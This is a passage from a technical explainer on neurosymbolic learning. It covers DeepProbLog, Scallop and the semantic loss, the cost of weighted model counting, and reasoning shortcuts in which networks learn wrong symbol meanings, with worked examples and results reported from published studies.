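Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes image A strongly towards 8 and image B slightly further towards 5. If training could change the scores directly with a step size of 1, one step would raise P(13) from 0.18 to 0.51. In practice, training changes the network's weights, which also affects how the network reads every other image.

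Most labels have several explanations, and the network's current probabilities determine how much it learns from each. Suppose the label is 8, the network reads A as a 1 (0.7) or a 7 (0.3), and it reads B as a 7 (0.6) or a 1 (0.4). The explanation 1 + 7 has probability 0.42 and 7 + 1 has probability 0.12, so q for reading A as a 1 is 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. The gradient therefore strengthens the reading that was already more probable. If A is really a 7, this example pushes the network in the wrong direction, and other examples have to correct it. Pairs labelled 0 or 18 are the most useful for this because each of those labels has only one explanation.

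### DeepProbLog and the weighted model count

In digit addition, the combinations that give a sum exclude one another, because an image can't be both a 3 and an 8, so their probabilities can be added. In many other programs, the combinations that give a result can overlap. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of a game in which a player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin lands heads. The training examples are pictures of the coins, labeled only with the outcome of the game.

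Suppose the network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and the current estimate for a red ball is 0.5. Adding the three gives 1.6, which can't be a probability. The sum counts some wins more than once, such as those with two heads. The correct calculation splits the wins into cases that don't overlap:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96.

The first term covers heads on the first coin, the second covers tails and then heads, and the third covers two tails and a red ball. This total is a weighted model count, the summed probability of all the symbol combinations that make a logical formula true.

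ProbLog is a language in which programmers attach probabilities to facts and write rules over them. DeepProbLog extends it by letting a neural network supply the probabilities. To answer a question, DeepProbLog selects the relevant rules and rewrites them as a formula over the symbols. It then compiles the formula into a circuit, with a multiplication for every "and" and an addition for every "or". The compiler arranges the circuit so that the branches of each "or" exclude one another and the parts of each "and" share no symbols, which ensures that adding and multiplying give the correct probabilities.

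The same circuit also gives the gradient. Each value travels through it together with its derivative, and the pairs combine by the ordinary rules of calculus:

(a, a′) + (b, b′) = (a + b, a′ + b′)
(a, a′) × (b, b′) = (ab, a′b + ab′).

In the coin game, the derivatives of the winning probability are 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the red ball. The second coin's derivative is small because the first coin has probably already won the game. The proportion of red balls is a parameter of the program rather than of a network, and DeepProbLog learns it along with the network's weights.

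### Accuracy on digit addition

In their longer paper, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain convolutional network on sums of two digits and on sums of two two-digit numbers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| | 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| | 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |
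| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| | 1,500 | 1.3 | 87.2 |
| | 150 | 0.8 | 72.7 |

With 3,000 examples, DeepProbLog came close to the accuracy the plain network reached with 30,000. With 300 examples, its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so that result is unreliable. DeepProbLog's advantage was much larger for two-digit numbers, where a plain network classifies inputs into 199 possible sums instead of 19. A perception network trained on one-digit sums scored 93.4% when used in the two-digit program without further training, which was not significantly different from the score of a network trained on the two-digit task.

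The program adds without error, but the network's misreadings still accumulate. Adding two one-digit numbers takes two correct readings and adding two two-digit numbers takes four, so 97.2% accuracy on the first task implies about 0.972², or 94.5%, on the second. At the same reading accuracy, the sum of two 15-digit numbers would be right about 65% of the time.

### Scallop and the most likely explanations

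DeepProbLog counts every explanation of an answer. In *Scallop*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) identified this as the main obstacle to solving larger problems and proposed reasoning only about the k most likely explanations, where the designer chooses k. They give formal guarantees on how much accuracy this loses relative to the exact count.

In the coin game, the three explanations of a win, from most to least likely, are heads on the first coin, a red ball, and heads on the second coin. Keeping only the most likely explanation (k = 1) gives an estimated probability of winning of 0.9. With k = 2 the estimate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and with k = 3 it is the exact 0.96. Dropping an explanation also removes its gradient, so with k = 1 the model learns nothing about the second coin or the urn from this example.

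Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in a second paper titled *Scallop*, developed the idea into a full language and also offered cheaper approximations. One replaces "and" by the minimum of the probabilities and "or" by the maximum, which gives 0.9 for the coin game. Another multiplies and adds as if explanations never overlapped and caps the result at 1, which gives 1. The best choice depended on the task, though keeping the top explanations was usually best and k = 3 was usually enough. They measured the training time per pass through the data, in seconds:

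| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 21,430 | 72 | 185 |
| Sum of three digits | 30,898 | 71 | 1,430 |
| Sum of four digits | did not finish | 77 | 4,329 |

DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000 examples of adding four digits. Four digits can add up to 18 in 670 ways. Scallop with k = 3 keeps three of these explanations, yet Li and colleagues report no loss of test accuracy.

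Their most striking comparison with a plain network is on a harder task, a simplified Pac-Man game on a five-by-five grid. The player must reach a flag without touching a ghost, and sees only an image of the grid. In the Scallop version, a perception network classifies each cell as containing the player, the flag, a ghost or nothing, and a short program searches for a ghost-free path. The only training signal is whether the game was won. After 50 training games, this model won 99.4% of its test games. A plain network that learned to choose moves directly from the image won 84.9% after 50,000. Li and colleagues note that their program contains the rules of the game, which the plain network had to discover. The thousandfold reduction in training games therefore shows how much it helps to supply the rules when someone can write them down.

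Scallop also works with less training data on handwritten formulas, where a 39-line program parses and evaluates a row of up to seven digits and arithmetic signs. It scored 97.9% with the full training set and 93.0% with a quarter of it. A competing neurosymbolic method that searches for explanations by reinforcement learning fell from 71.7% to 5.1%, but another, designed specifically for this task, did as well as Scallop or slightly better, with 98.5% and 93.3%. On questions about real photographs, Huang and colleagues reported 84.2% for the first version of Scallop, about 12 points more than a model assembled from neural modules and 22 points more than a transformer.

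Most of the remaining errors came from perception. In a task about family relationships described in text, Scallop's language model correctly extracted only 85% of the stated relationships, and the program can't recover a relationship that the network misread. This is one reason researchers now try large pretrained models in place of a trained perception network.

### The same logic as a training penalty

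The semantic loss uses the weighted model count only during training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced it for cases in which a designer knows a logical condition that the network's outputs should satisfy. If the network gives each yes-or-no output Yᵢ a probability pᵢ, the semantic loss of a condition α is

−log Σ over assignments y that satisfy α of [ Π pᵢ over outputs that are true in y × Π (1 − pᵢ) over outputs that are false ].

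Suppose a network has three outputs, exactly one of which should be true. If it gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that exactly one is true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.488, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that chance, is 0.72. With probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss is 0.04. The loss doesn't depend on which output is the right one, so it can be computed on unlabelled examples. Adding it to a standard classifier gave results at or near the state of the art at the time on several image collections with few labels.

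If α is "the two digits add up to 13", the semantic loss equals DeepProbLog's training loss for the label 13. The methods differ mainly after training, when DeepProbLog still runs the program on every new input, while a network trained with a semantic loss runs without it. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) also describes the semantic loss as limited to propositional logic, which has a fixed list of true-or-false statements. DeepProbLog uses first-order logic, in which a rule with variables applies to any number of objects.

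In *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) measured how much the penalty helps. In one task, a network has to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points on a small grid. Without the penalty, the network got 86% of individual edges right, but only 7.0% of its outputs were connected paths. The semantic loss raised this to 69.9%, and the share of completely correct paths rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. Adding a term that rewards confidence in a single valid output raised the share of valid paths to 91.6%. Results improved less when the task was to find the lowest-weight route across maps from the game Warcraft, where the semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 56.9% to 67.4%, and the added term raised it to 69.8%.

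All of these networks still produced some invalid paths, because the penalty is a soft constraint. A user who needs a valid path every time has to add a check or a solver after the network. The user also can't inspect the network's reasoning. Marra and colleagues point out that an explicit program shows which symbols led to an answer, and that a person can correct a wrong symbol and get a better answer. The rule is also harder to change, because a network trained with a penalty holds it only in its weights, whereas the DeepProbLog model went from one-digit to two-digit sums through a change to its program.

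The network runs faster this way because it uses no logic once training is over. However, a penalty can distort what it learns. Ahmed and colleagues trained a generator of Super Mario levels with a semantic loss requiring every pipe to have the correct parts in the correct places. When the penalty was too strong, the generator satisfied it by leaving pipes out. Introducing the penalty late and raising it gradually solved this, and the final generator produced nearly twice as many valid levels as the plain generator while keeping about 82% of the pipe tiles.

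### The cost of counting every combination

Both DeepProbLog and the semantic loss depend on weighted model counting, which is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as counting the settings of some true-or-false variables that make a formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Deciding whether any solution exists is already hard in general, and counting solutions is at least as hard. Thirty true-or-false symbols have over a billion combinations, and computer scientists expect every exact method to need exponential time on some formulas.

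A compiled circuit avoids much of this work when the problem has repeated parts. Four digits have 10,000 combinations, but a circuit that keeps a running total needs only 570 multiplications. Combining the first two digits takes 100 multiplications and gives 19 possible totals. Combining these totals with the third digit takes 190 more and gives 28 totals, and the fourth digit takes another 280. Once a circuit exists, calculating the probability and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But Ahmed and colleagues note that in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula, so compiling doesn't always reduce the total work.

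The circuit's structure depends on the program and the label, not on the images, so many examples can use the same circuit. Manhaeve and colleagues needed 19 circuits for their one-digit task, one for each sum. Building a circuit took about 0.01 seconds, and running it together with the network took 0.002 seconds. On their largest program, a simplified poker game, building took 1.3 seconds and running took 0.05 seconds.

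Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared the two languages again. On two-digit-image sums, DeepProbLog trained slightly faster than Scallop, at 5.8 against 6.5 milliseconds per example. Li and colleagues had found it about 300 times slower, and reuse of circuits may explain part of the difference. On a harder task, deciding whether a picture contains a red shape above a blue circle, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per example and Scallop 13. In a toy task about people and their workplaces, DeepProbLog used about 3.8 gigabytes of memory and Scallop 0.3. Exact counting can therefore be efficient for a small program with few distinct questions, but the time and memory it needs grow quickly with the number of possible explanations.

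### Ways to reduce the cost

Scallop discards unlikely explanations, and other recent methods reduce computing time in other ways. KLay, which Marra and colleagues review, rearranges circuits so that a graphics processor can evaluate many of their nodes at once. This speeds up each pass but doesn't help when a circuit is too large to build.

A-NeSI trains additional neural networks to estimate the answers' probabilities instead of counting. It trains them on the results of running the program on many simulated symbols, because running a program forwards usually takes little computation. For example, adding two given digits takes one step, while finding and weighing every pair that sums to 13 takes many. Once trained, the networks produce estimates quickly, but a designer has to check the quality of the estimates for each task.

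*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) introduced DPNL, which avoids listing all the explanations in advance. DPNL sets one symbol at a time and calls an oracle, a procedure that checks whether the symbols chosen so far already settle the answer. In the example with the label 13, the search might first set image A to 3. The oracle finds that no value of B can now give 13, so the search drops this branch without trying any value for B. P(13) is then at most 0.2. Next, the search sets A to 8 and B to 5, which gives 13 and adds 0.18 to the total. Only the combination of 8 and 6 is left, with a probability of 0.02, so P(13) is between 0.18 and 0.20.

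A variant called ApproxDPNL can stop at this point and return the two bounds, and the exact probability is guaranteed to lie between them. Scallop's top explanations also give an approximation, but DPNL's bounds show how far off it could be for a given input. The method's speed depends on how early the oracle can close off branches. If the program's answer can't be determined until the last symbol is set, as when it checks whether an even number of symbols are true, the search has to visit every combination.

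### The program does not have to be differentiable

None of these calculations involves differentiating the rule for addition. DPNL's result is a sum of products of the network's probabilities, and such a sum has a gradient even if the program that selected its terms is ordinary computer code, so the program only has to give correct answers.

EM-NeSy makes the separation more explicit. It first computes the probability of each symbol given the label (the q in the table above), then trains the network with those probabilities as targets. In the example, it trains the network to read image A as an 8 and image B as a 5. The gradient for each score is p − q, as before. Marra and colleagues confirm that EM-NeSy with exact inference recovers the standard gradient. The method works with any reasoning engine that can supply q.

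These methods let the designer use almost any program, but computing q exactly requires the same weighted count as before. If an engine approximates q, the network trains on a different signal and may lose the exact method's guarantees. The objection that counting takes a lot of computation is therefore stronger than the objection that networks can't be trained through logic.

### What the designer has to supply

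The designer has to provide the symbols, the possible values of each symbol and a program that is correct for all of them. This can take very little code. In the digit-addition example in Scallop's documentation, the code declares one symbol for each image, gives each the possible values 0 to 9, lists the 19 possible sums and adds a single rule, sum_2(a + b) = digit_1(a), digit_2(b). The Pac-Man program takes 31 lines. Someone has to write such a program for each new task, and Sinha and colleagues note that most systems still rely on knowledge written by hand. Even with a correct program, the network may not learn the intended meanings of the symbols.

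The program can have gaps if the designer knows what kind of step is missing. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program that goes through a list comparing neighbouring numbers but leaves a small network to learn when to swap them. After training on lists of at most six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without error. The designer still had to supply the loop through the list, which allowed the model to handle longer lists.

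An omission that the designer doesn't know about is more harmful. Suppose the list of possible digit values stops at 8. The perception network then can't report a 9, and since it reads each image separately, at best it gets only the pairs without a 9 right. If all digits are equally common, 19% of pairs contain a 9, so accuracy can't exceed 81% with any amount of data. No two digits on the list add up to 18, so that label has zero probability whatever the network does. Its loss is infinite, which would at least alert the designer.

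Other omissions cause no visible error. The addition program, for example, assumes that every label is the true sum. To test the effect of wrong labels, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 18. They compared the plain network, the original program, and a version of the program with an added rule that a label is random with some probability ν, which the model learns. The table gives accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test data.

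| Share of random labels | Plain network | Addition rule only | Addition and noise rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| 40% | 82.5 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| 60% | 52.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 46.4 | 73.2 |

The incomplete program did surprisingly well up to 60%, because the effects of random labels largely cancel out, while correct labels all push the network in the same direction. At 80% it lost half its accuracy, and the extra rule recovered much of the loss.

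The extra rule weakens the effect of labels that are probably wrong. Suppose the network is nearly certain that image A is a 3, gives 8 a probability of only 0.001, and reads image B as a 5 with probability 0.9, but the label is 13. Under the addition rule alone, the only explanation is that A is an 8, so the example pushes the network towards 8 with almost full force. With the noise rule and ν = 0.2, the label could come from a true sum, which contributes 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.00072 to its probability, or from a random label, which contributes 0.2/19 = 0.0105. The true sum is only about 6% likely to be the source, so the push towards 8 shrinks to about 6% of its former strength.

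When 80% of the labels were random, the model estimated the share at 0.803. It could learn this number because the designer had already specified a rule that spreads errors evenly over the 19 sums. Labels that were systematically wrong, such as always one too high, would not fit that rule.

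## Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a digit adder has only two training examples. One is a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other is a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network that reads every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6 fits both labels as well as one that reads the digits correctly, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce reasoning shortcuts, which are learned assignments of wrong meanings to symbols that still yield correct final answers.

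The loss compares only final answers, so it is the same for both networks, even with more pictures of the same pairs. Adding two new pairs would make the losses differ. A pair of 5s labeled 10 forces the network to read a 5 as a 5, which also fixes how it reads a 4. A 5 and a 3 labeled 8 then fix how it reads a 3 and a 2.

### Relabellings that change no answer

Write c for the true symbols in an input, b for the program and a for the relabelling that the network has learned. The model gives the right answer on all its training data if

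b(a(c)) = b(c)

for every combination c in that data. The relabelling that leaves every symbol alone always satisfies this condition. Any other relabelling that satisfies it is a shortcut.

The exclusive-or function has a shortcut even when the training data are complete. The input is two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every answer right, because (0,0) becomes (1,1), which still match, and (0,1) becomes (1,0), which still differ. No training example can therefore reveal the swap.

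A network that sees both images at once has many more shortcuts than one that reads each image separately, because it can relabel each pair as a whole. It can read either matching pair as (0,0) or (1,1), and either differing pair as (0,1) or (1,0). With two choices for each of the four pairs, 2⁴ = 16 relabellings fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. A network that reads each image separately has only four possible relabellings: keep the two values, swap them, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two make every answer 0, which doesn't fit the data, so the swap is the only shortcut.

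Reading each digit separately removes all shortcuts from full digit addition. Only two 0s add up to 0, so that label determines how the network must read a 0. When a 0 appears with any other digit, the label is that digit, which determines how the network must read it too. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) compared joint and separate reading using DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method that replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For each method, the researchers trained models on every possible combination of symbols and kept 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the network saw all the images together, between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut for digit addition, as had all of them for the exclusive-or of three bits. When it read each symbol separately,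 none had. Swapping 0 and 1 does not work as a shortcut with three bits, because flipping all three changes the answer.

### Pedestrians read as red lights

Shortcuts do the most damage when a designer reuses the symbols with a new rule. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car whose program says to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A perception network that reports a red light whenever it sees either one makes the car stop whenever it should. But if the same network is used in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, the ambulance could hit a pedestrian that the network has reported as a red light.

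| Scene | Symbols the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stops (right) | Goes (right) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops (right) | Goes (wrong) |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stops (right) | Goes (wrong) |
| Neither | Neither | Goes (right) | Goes (right) |

The new rule is correct, and testing the ordinary car would not have revealed the problem. The car's explanations would also have been misleading, since it would have given a red light as the reason for stopping at a pedestrian. Formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically, has the same weakness. A proof that the ambulance always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on would be valid, but it would not show that the ambulance stops for real pedestrians.

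A shortcut does no harm if a user only needs correct answers to the same question on the same kind of input. DeepProbLog's outputs are still consistent with the program, whatever the symbols mean. But the user loses the ability to reuse the symbols, read explanations from them or correct them by hand, which are some of the main reasons for having explicit symbols.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues set out the theory in their 2026 introduction. The number of shortcuts in a task is the number of relabellings that satisfy the condition, minus one for the correct reading:

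number of shortcuts = Σ over relabellings a of [b(a(c)) = b(c) for every c in the training data] − 1,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The sum covers only the relabellings that the perception network can compute.

The count therefore depends on the program, the combinations in the training data, the network's architecture and the loss. If the program is 2C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are bits, each of the four combinations has its own answer and there are no shortcuts. If the program is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the answer 1, and a network that sees both bits at once has 3³ = 27 valid relabellings. The two extra pairs for the digit adder showed the effect of the training data. The architecture determines which relabellings the network can compute, and a designer can add terms to the loss that penalize some of them.

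If the network can relabel whole combinations of symbols and the data include all of them, each answer multiplies the number of valid relabellings by M^M, where M is the number of combinations that produce that answer. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, so the answer 9 alone contributes a factor of 10^10, or ten billion.

The formula counts only relabellings that always give the same reading for the same symbols. A network can also mix relabellings, for instance by giving half its probability to each of two valid readings. With DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, if the formula gives zero, there are no mixed shortcuts either, and a network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right symbols. The tool countrss estimates the formula's count before training, as long as the network reads each symbol separately.

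### Why answer accuracy does not bound symbol errors

The introduction also reviews an impossibility result that uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of symbol combinations that a training label rules out. Its maximum is one less than the total number of combinations, reached when each label leaves only one combination possible. The driving example has three yes-or-no symbols (green light, red light and pedestrian), which form eight combinations. If the car may go only on a green light with no red light and no pedestrian, the label "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one. With equal numbers of both labels, the knowledge complexity is 4, below the maximum of 7.

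According to the theorem, whenever the value is below the maximum, some perception network has zero error on the answers and infinite error on the symbols. The error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the truth. A network that is certain of a wrong symbol gives the true one a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite. So low error on the answers puts no limit on the error in the symbols, even with unlimited data.

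This result shows that such a network is possible, but not how often training produces one. It also assumes a network that can compute any function of the whole input. Another theorem in the introduction covers the case where the same network reads each of k images separately. If k copies of one symbol never give the same answer as k copies of another, the share of wrong symbols is at most a constant times the k-th root of the share of wrong answers. Addition meets this condition, since two 5s make 10 and no other digit added to itself does. Exclusive-or doesn't, because (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0.

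For two digits this is a square root, so 1% wrong answers could go with about 10% wrong symbols. Suppose the network reads a fraction p of the 5s as 6s. It then misreads both images in a fraction p² of the pairs of 5s and answers 12 instead of 10. The guarantee therefore needs such pairs in the training data. The adder with two examples has none, and it has shortcuts even though its program passes the test.

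### Symmetries in the constraints

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In their first example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network has to give each a different value. The only other rules are that the first and last values add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2 can go to the outer images, and each pair can go in either order without affecting the other, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings satisfy the rules. Labelling the second image as a 1 leaves two readings, and also labelling the first as a 0 leaves one.

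They prove that a set of rules can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two values in a valid reading never gives another valid reading. This condition is not sufficient, because cycling three or more values can preserve the rules even when no swap does. Suppose three images take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each value must be one more than the last, with 0 coming after 2. Then (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) are all valid. Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 does not.

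Takemura and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds all the alternative readings and another that adds rules until only the intended one is left. The second takes at most as many steps as there are alternatives. Both can be slow on large problems. Deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so it probably has no fast method, and counting shortcuts is #P-complete. The designer also has to state the intended reading in advance.

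Most of their analysis covers only readings that give every symbol a different value, which can hide shortcuts. Another of their examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If all five digits must have different values, only the correct reading works. If digits can share a value, a network can also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. Such merging is common in practice. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) found that DeepProbLog models trained on a restricted set of digit sums used only about a third of the available digit values.

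### Scoring each symbol separately

If a task has a shortcut that nobody can remove, the network should at least be uncertain about the symbols involved. In the exclusive-or task, an image pair showing 1 and 0 has the answer 1, and the readings (1,0) and (0,1) fit the data equally well. The network should therefore give each of them a probability of one half, and give (0,0) and (1,1) a probability of zero.

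A network that scores each image separately can't represent this. To leave both images uncertain, it has to give each one a 0.5 probability of being a 1. The model multiplies the two scores, so all four combinations get 0.25, including the two that give the wrong answer. The probability of the correct answer drops to 0.5, which training penalizes.

If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second images are 1s, the probability of the answer 1 is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This equals 1 only if one of p and q is 1 and the other is 0. Training on the answers therefore pushes the network towards certainty in one of the two readings, but the data don't determine which. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 introduction cites a proof that the independence assumption used here prevents a network from being suitably uncertain with most programs.

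Marra and colleagues argue, however, that such results apply only to models that assume independence, which is a modelling choice. They list several kinds of neurosymbolic model in which symbols depend directly on one another. DeepProbLog's basic random choices are independent, but its rules can make symbols dependent by giving them a shared cause. For example, a program can toss one hidden coin and set the two symbols to (1,0) for heads and (0,1) for tails.

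Dropping the assumption is not enough. A model that can represent the even split fits the answers equally well with that split or with certainty in (0,1). Training on answers alone therefore doesn't favor the split, so the designer has to add something that does.

### Showing which symbols are uncertain

A method called bears trains several perception networks and adds loss terms that push them towards different shortcuts. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while both label green lights correctly. Averaging their outputs gives high uncertainty for pedestrians and red lights and low uncertainty for green lights. Five to ten networks are usually enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step, so each can depend on the others. It matches or improves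 on bears in calibration.

In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) instead take one trained network, apply every symmetry, meaning every reversible relabelling that leaves all the answers unchanged, and average the results. If the exclusive-or network is certain of (0,1), the swap gives (1,0), and the average assigns each a probability of one half. Both readings have the same answer, so averaging doesn't change accuracy on the answers. On digit tasks with known shortcuts, the averaged predictions were better calibrated than those of an ensemble of networks trained to differ. The result is exact only if the relabellings are symmetries of the data as well as of the program.

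These methods help a user decide which symbols to distrust and what to label, but none of them corrects the symbols. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the most uncertain symbols worked better when bears estimated the uncertainty than when an ordinary neurosymbolic model did.

### What it takes to fix the symbols

One way to correct the symbols is to train on several tasks that share them, because a relabelling must then preserve the answers to every task. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on three pairs of digits. They measured digit recognition by the F1 score, averaged over all the digits, with 100 as a perfect score. For the digit 4, for example, F1 combines the share of reported 4s that are correct with the share of actual 4s that the network reports. A model trained only on sums scored 0.0, one trained only on products scored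 37.6, and one trained on both scored 99.8.

Whether a second task rules out every wrong reading depends on the task. Adding the question "is the first digit larger?" to the two-example adder rules out the original shortcut, but reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gives the right answers. The 2026 introduction proposes products as a better choice and states that sums and products together leave only the correct reading of these two examples. That is too strong, since swapping 4 and 5 changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5. Adding a third pair that shares a digit with each of the others, such as 5 and 3, would leave only the correct reading.

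A designer can also add rules. For example, the car's program could state that a red and a green light never occur together. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. The designer has to know which rule is missing, and adding one isn't always possible. For example, any rule added to addition would turn it into a different operation.

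The usual test for this problem is a version of digit addition with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. A network can then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right, because 4 + 8 and 5 + 7, for example, both make 12. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits. The digit score is much worse than guessing because the network consistently misread the digits. The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols.

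Labelling every 4 and every 9 left the digit score at 0.1. An entropy penalty alone, which pushes the network to use all ten digit values about equally often, did no better. Using both raised the score to 88.0. Adding a reconstruction loss, which trains a second network to redraw each image from its symbol and so discourages merging two digits, raised it to 96.2. With the semantic loss, the same three remedies brought the digit score only to 47.2, so a combination that works for one method may fail for another.

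Andolfi and Giunchiglia achieved a similar result with one labelled image per digit. Their perception network turns each image into a point in space, and each digit has a prototype, the average position of its labelled examples. The network gives a digit a probability proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the image to the prototype. If an image's squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 4, 3 to the prototype for 9, and much larger to the others, the network gives 4 a probability of 0.88. A single labelled image therefore affects how the network classifies every image near it. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same labels, with more than 150 altered copies of the images, gave a digit score of only 55. The method works if images of the same symbol form clusters.

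The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores for symbols with and without each remedy.

| Task | Added knowledge | Without | With | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit pairs | Products as well as sums | 0.0 | 99.8 | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 |
| Even or odd pairs | Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 0.1 | Same |
| Even or odd pairs | The same labels and an entropy penalty | 0.1 | 88.0 | Same |
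| Even or odd pairs | One labelled image per digit, with prototypes | 4 | 96 | Andolfi and Giunchiglia |
| Coloured shapes | One labelled image per shape and colour, with prototypes | 25 | 94 | Same |
| Real driving scenes | Labels for the 21 symbols | 39.4 | 60.5 | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 |
| Real driving scenes | 126 labelled images, with prototypes | 8 | 16 | Andolfi and Giunchiglia |

The remedies work much less well on real driving scenes. The two studies' scores on these scenes are not directly comparable because their setups differed. The rise from 8 to 16 is also smaller than the standard deviation of 15 between runs. The prototypes did clearly reduce merging of symbols, however. Labels for the driving symbols lowered the answer score from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of those labels were poor, and for many scenes they marked the reasons for turning left as absent when they were present.

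Prototypes also lose much of their benefit when labels are missing. On the coloured shapes, the score fell from 94 to 65 when one symbol had no label, and to 42 when two had none. People can try to name the symbols after training instead, as they have with symbols learned from leaf images. Renaming can fix a network that swaps 4 and 9, but not one that reads both as 4.

### Concept bottleneck models

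Concept bottleneck models start from labelled symbols and learn the rule. A perception network predicts symbols with human names, such as "pedestrian", and a second part, typically a linear formula, computes the answer from them. Training compares the predicted symbols with human labels and the answers with the correct ones. A user can inspect the symbols and correct a wrong one, as with a neurosymbolic model, but nobody has to write the program.

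The main drawback is the need for labels, which Marra and colleagues contrast with the promise that neurosymbolic models can learn from final answers alone. Newer versions get labels from pretrained models that connect images with text. This saves human work, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that such models fail to identify even some basic visual concepts.

On the driving scenes, a concept bottleneck model with symbol labels scored 62.1 on the symbols and 70.8 on the answers. DeepProbLog with symbol labels scored 60.5 and 68.2, so the fixed program did not improve accuracy once the symbols had labels. The program did guarantee that every output followed the traffic rules, which a learned formula does not.

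Without labels, these models have more shortcuts than models with a fixed program, because both the symbols and the rule can be wrong. Labels don't remove all of these joint shortcuts. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A model could correctly read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1 and then learn the rule "first minus second". This rule gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1. Exclusive-or as a fixed program would give the right answer for that pair from the same symbols.

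## Networks wired together to match the question

The digit adder runs the same program on every input, but different questions about a picture can need different computations. "How many cubes are there?" requires counting, while "Is there a red shape above a circle?" requires two searches and a check of positions. A neural module network assembles a new network for each question from a shared set of small trained networks, called modules. The layout specifies which modules to use and how to connect them. The designer chooses the kinds of module and how to derive a layout from a sentence, and training determines what each module computes.

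Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, derived the network's layout from the question's grammar. A standard parser, which works out the grammatical relations in a sentence, reduces the question about the red shape to an expression like is(red, above(circle)). Fixed rules then turn each word into a module according to its place in the expression. The innermost words become modules that search the picture, intermediate words become modules that shift or combine the search results, and the outermost word becomes a module that gives the answer.

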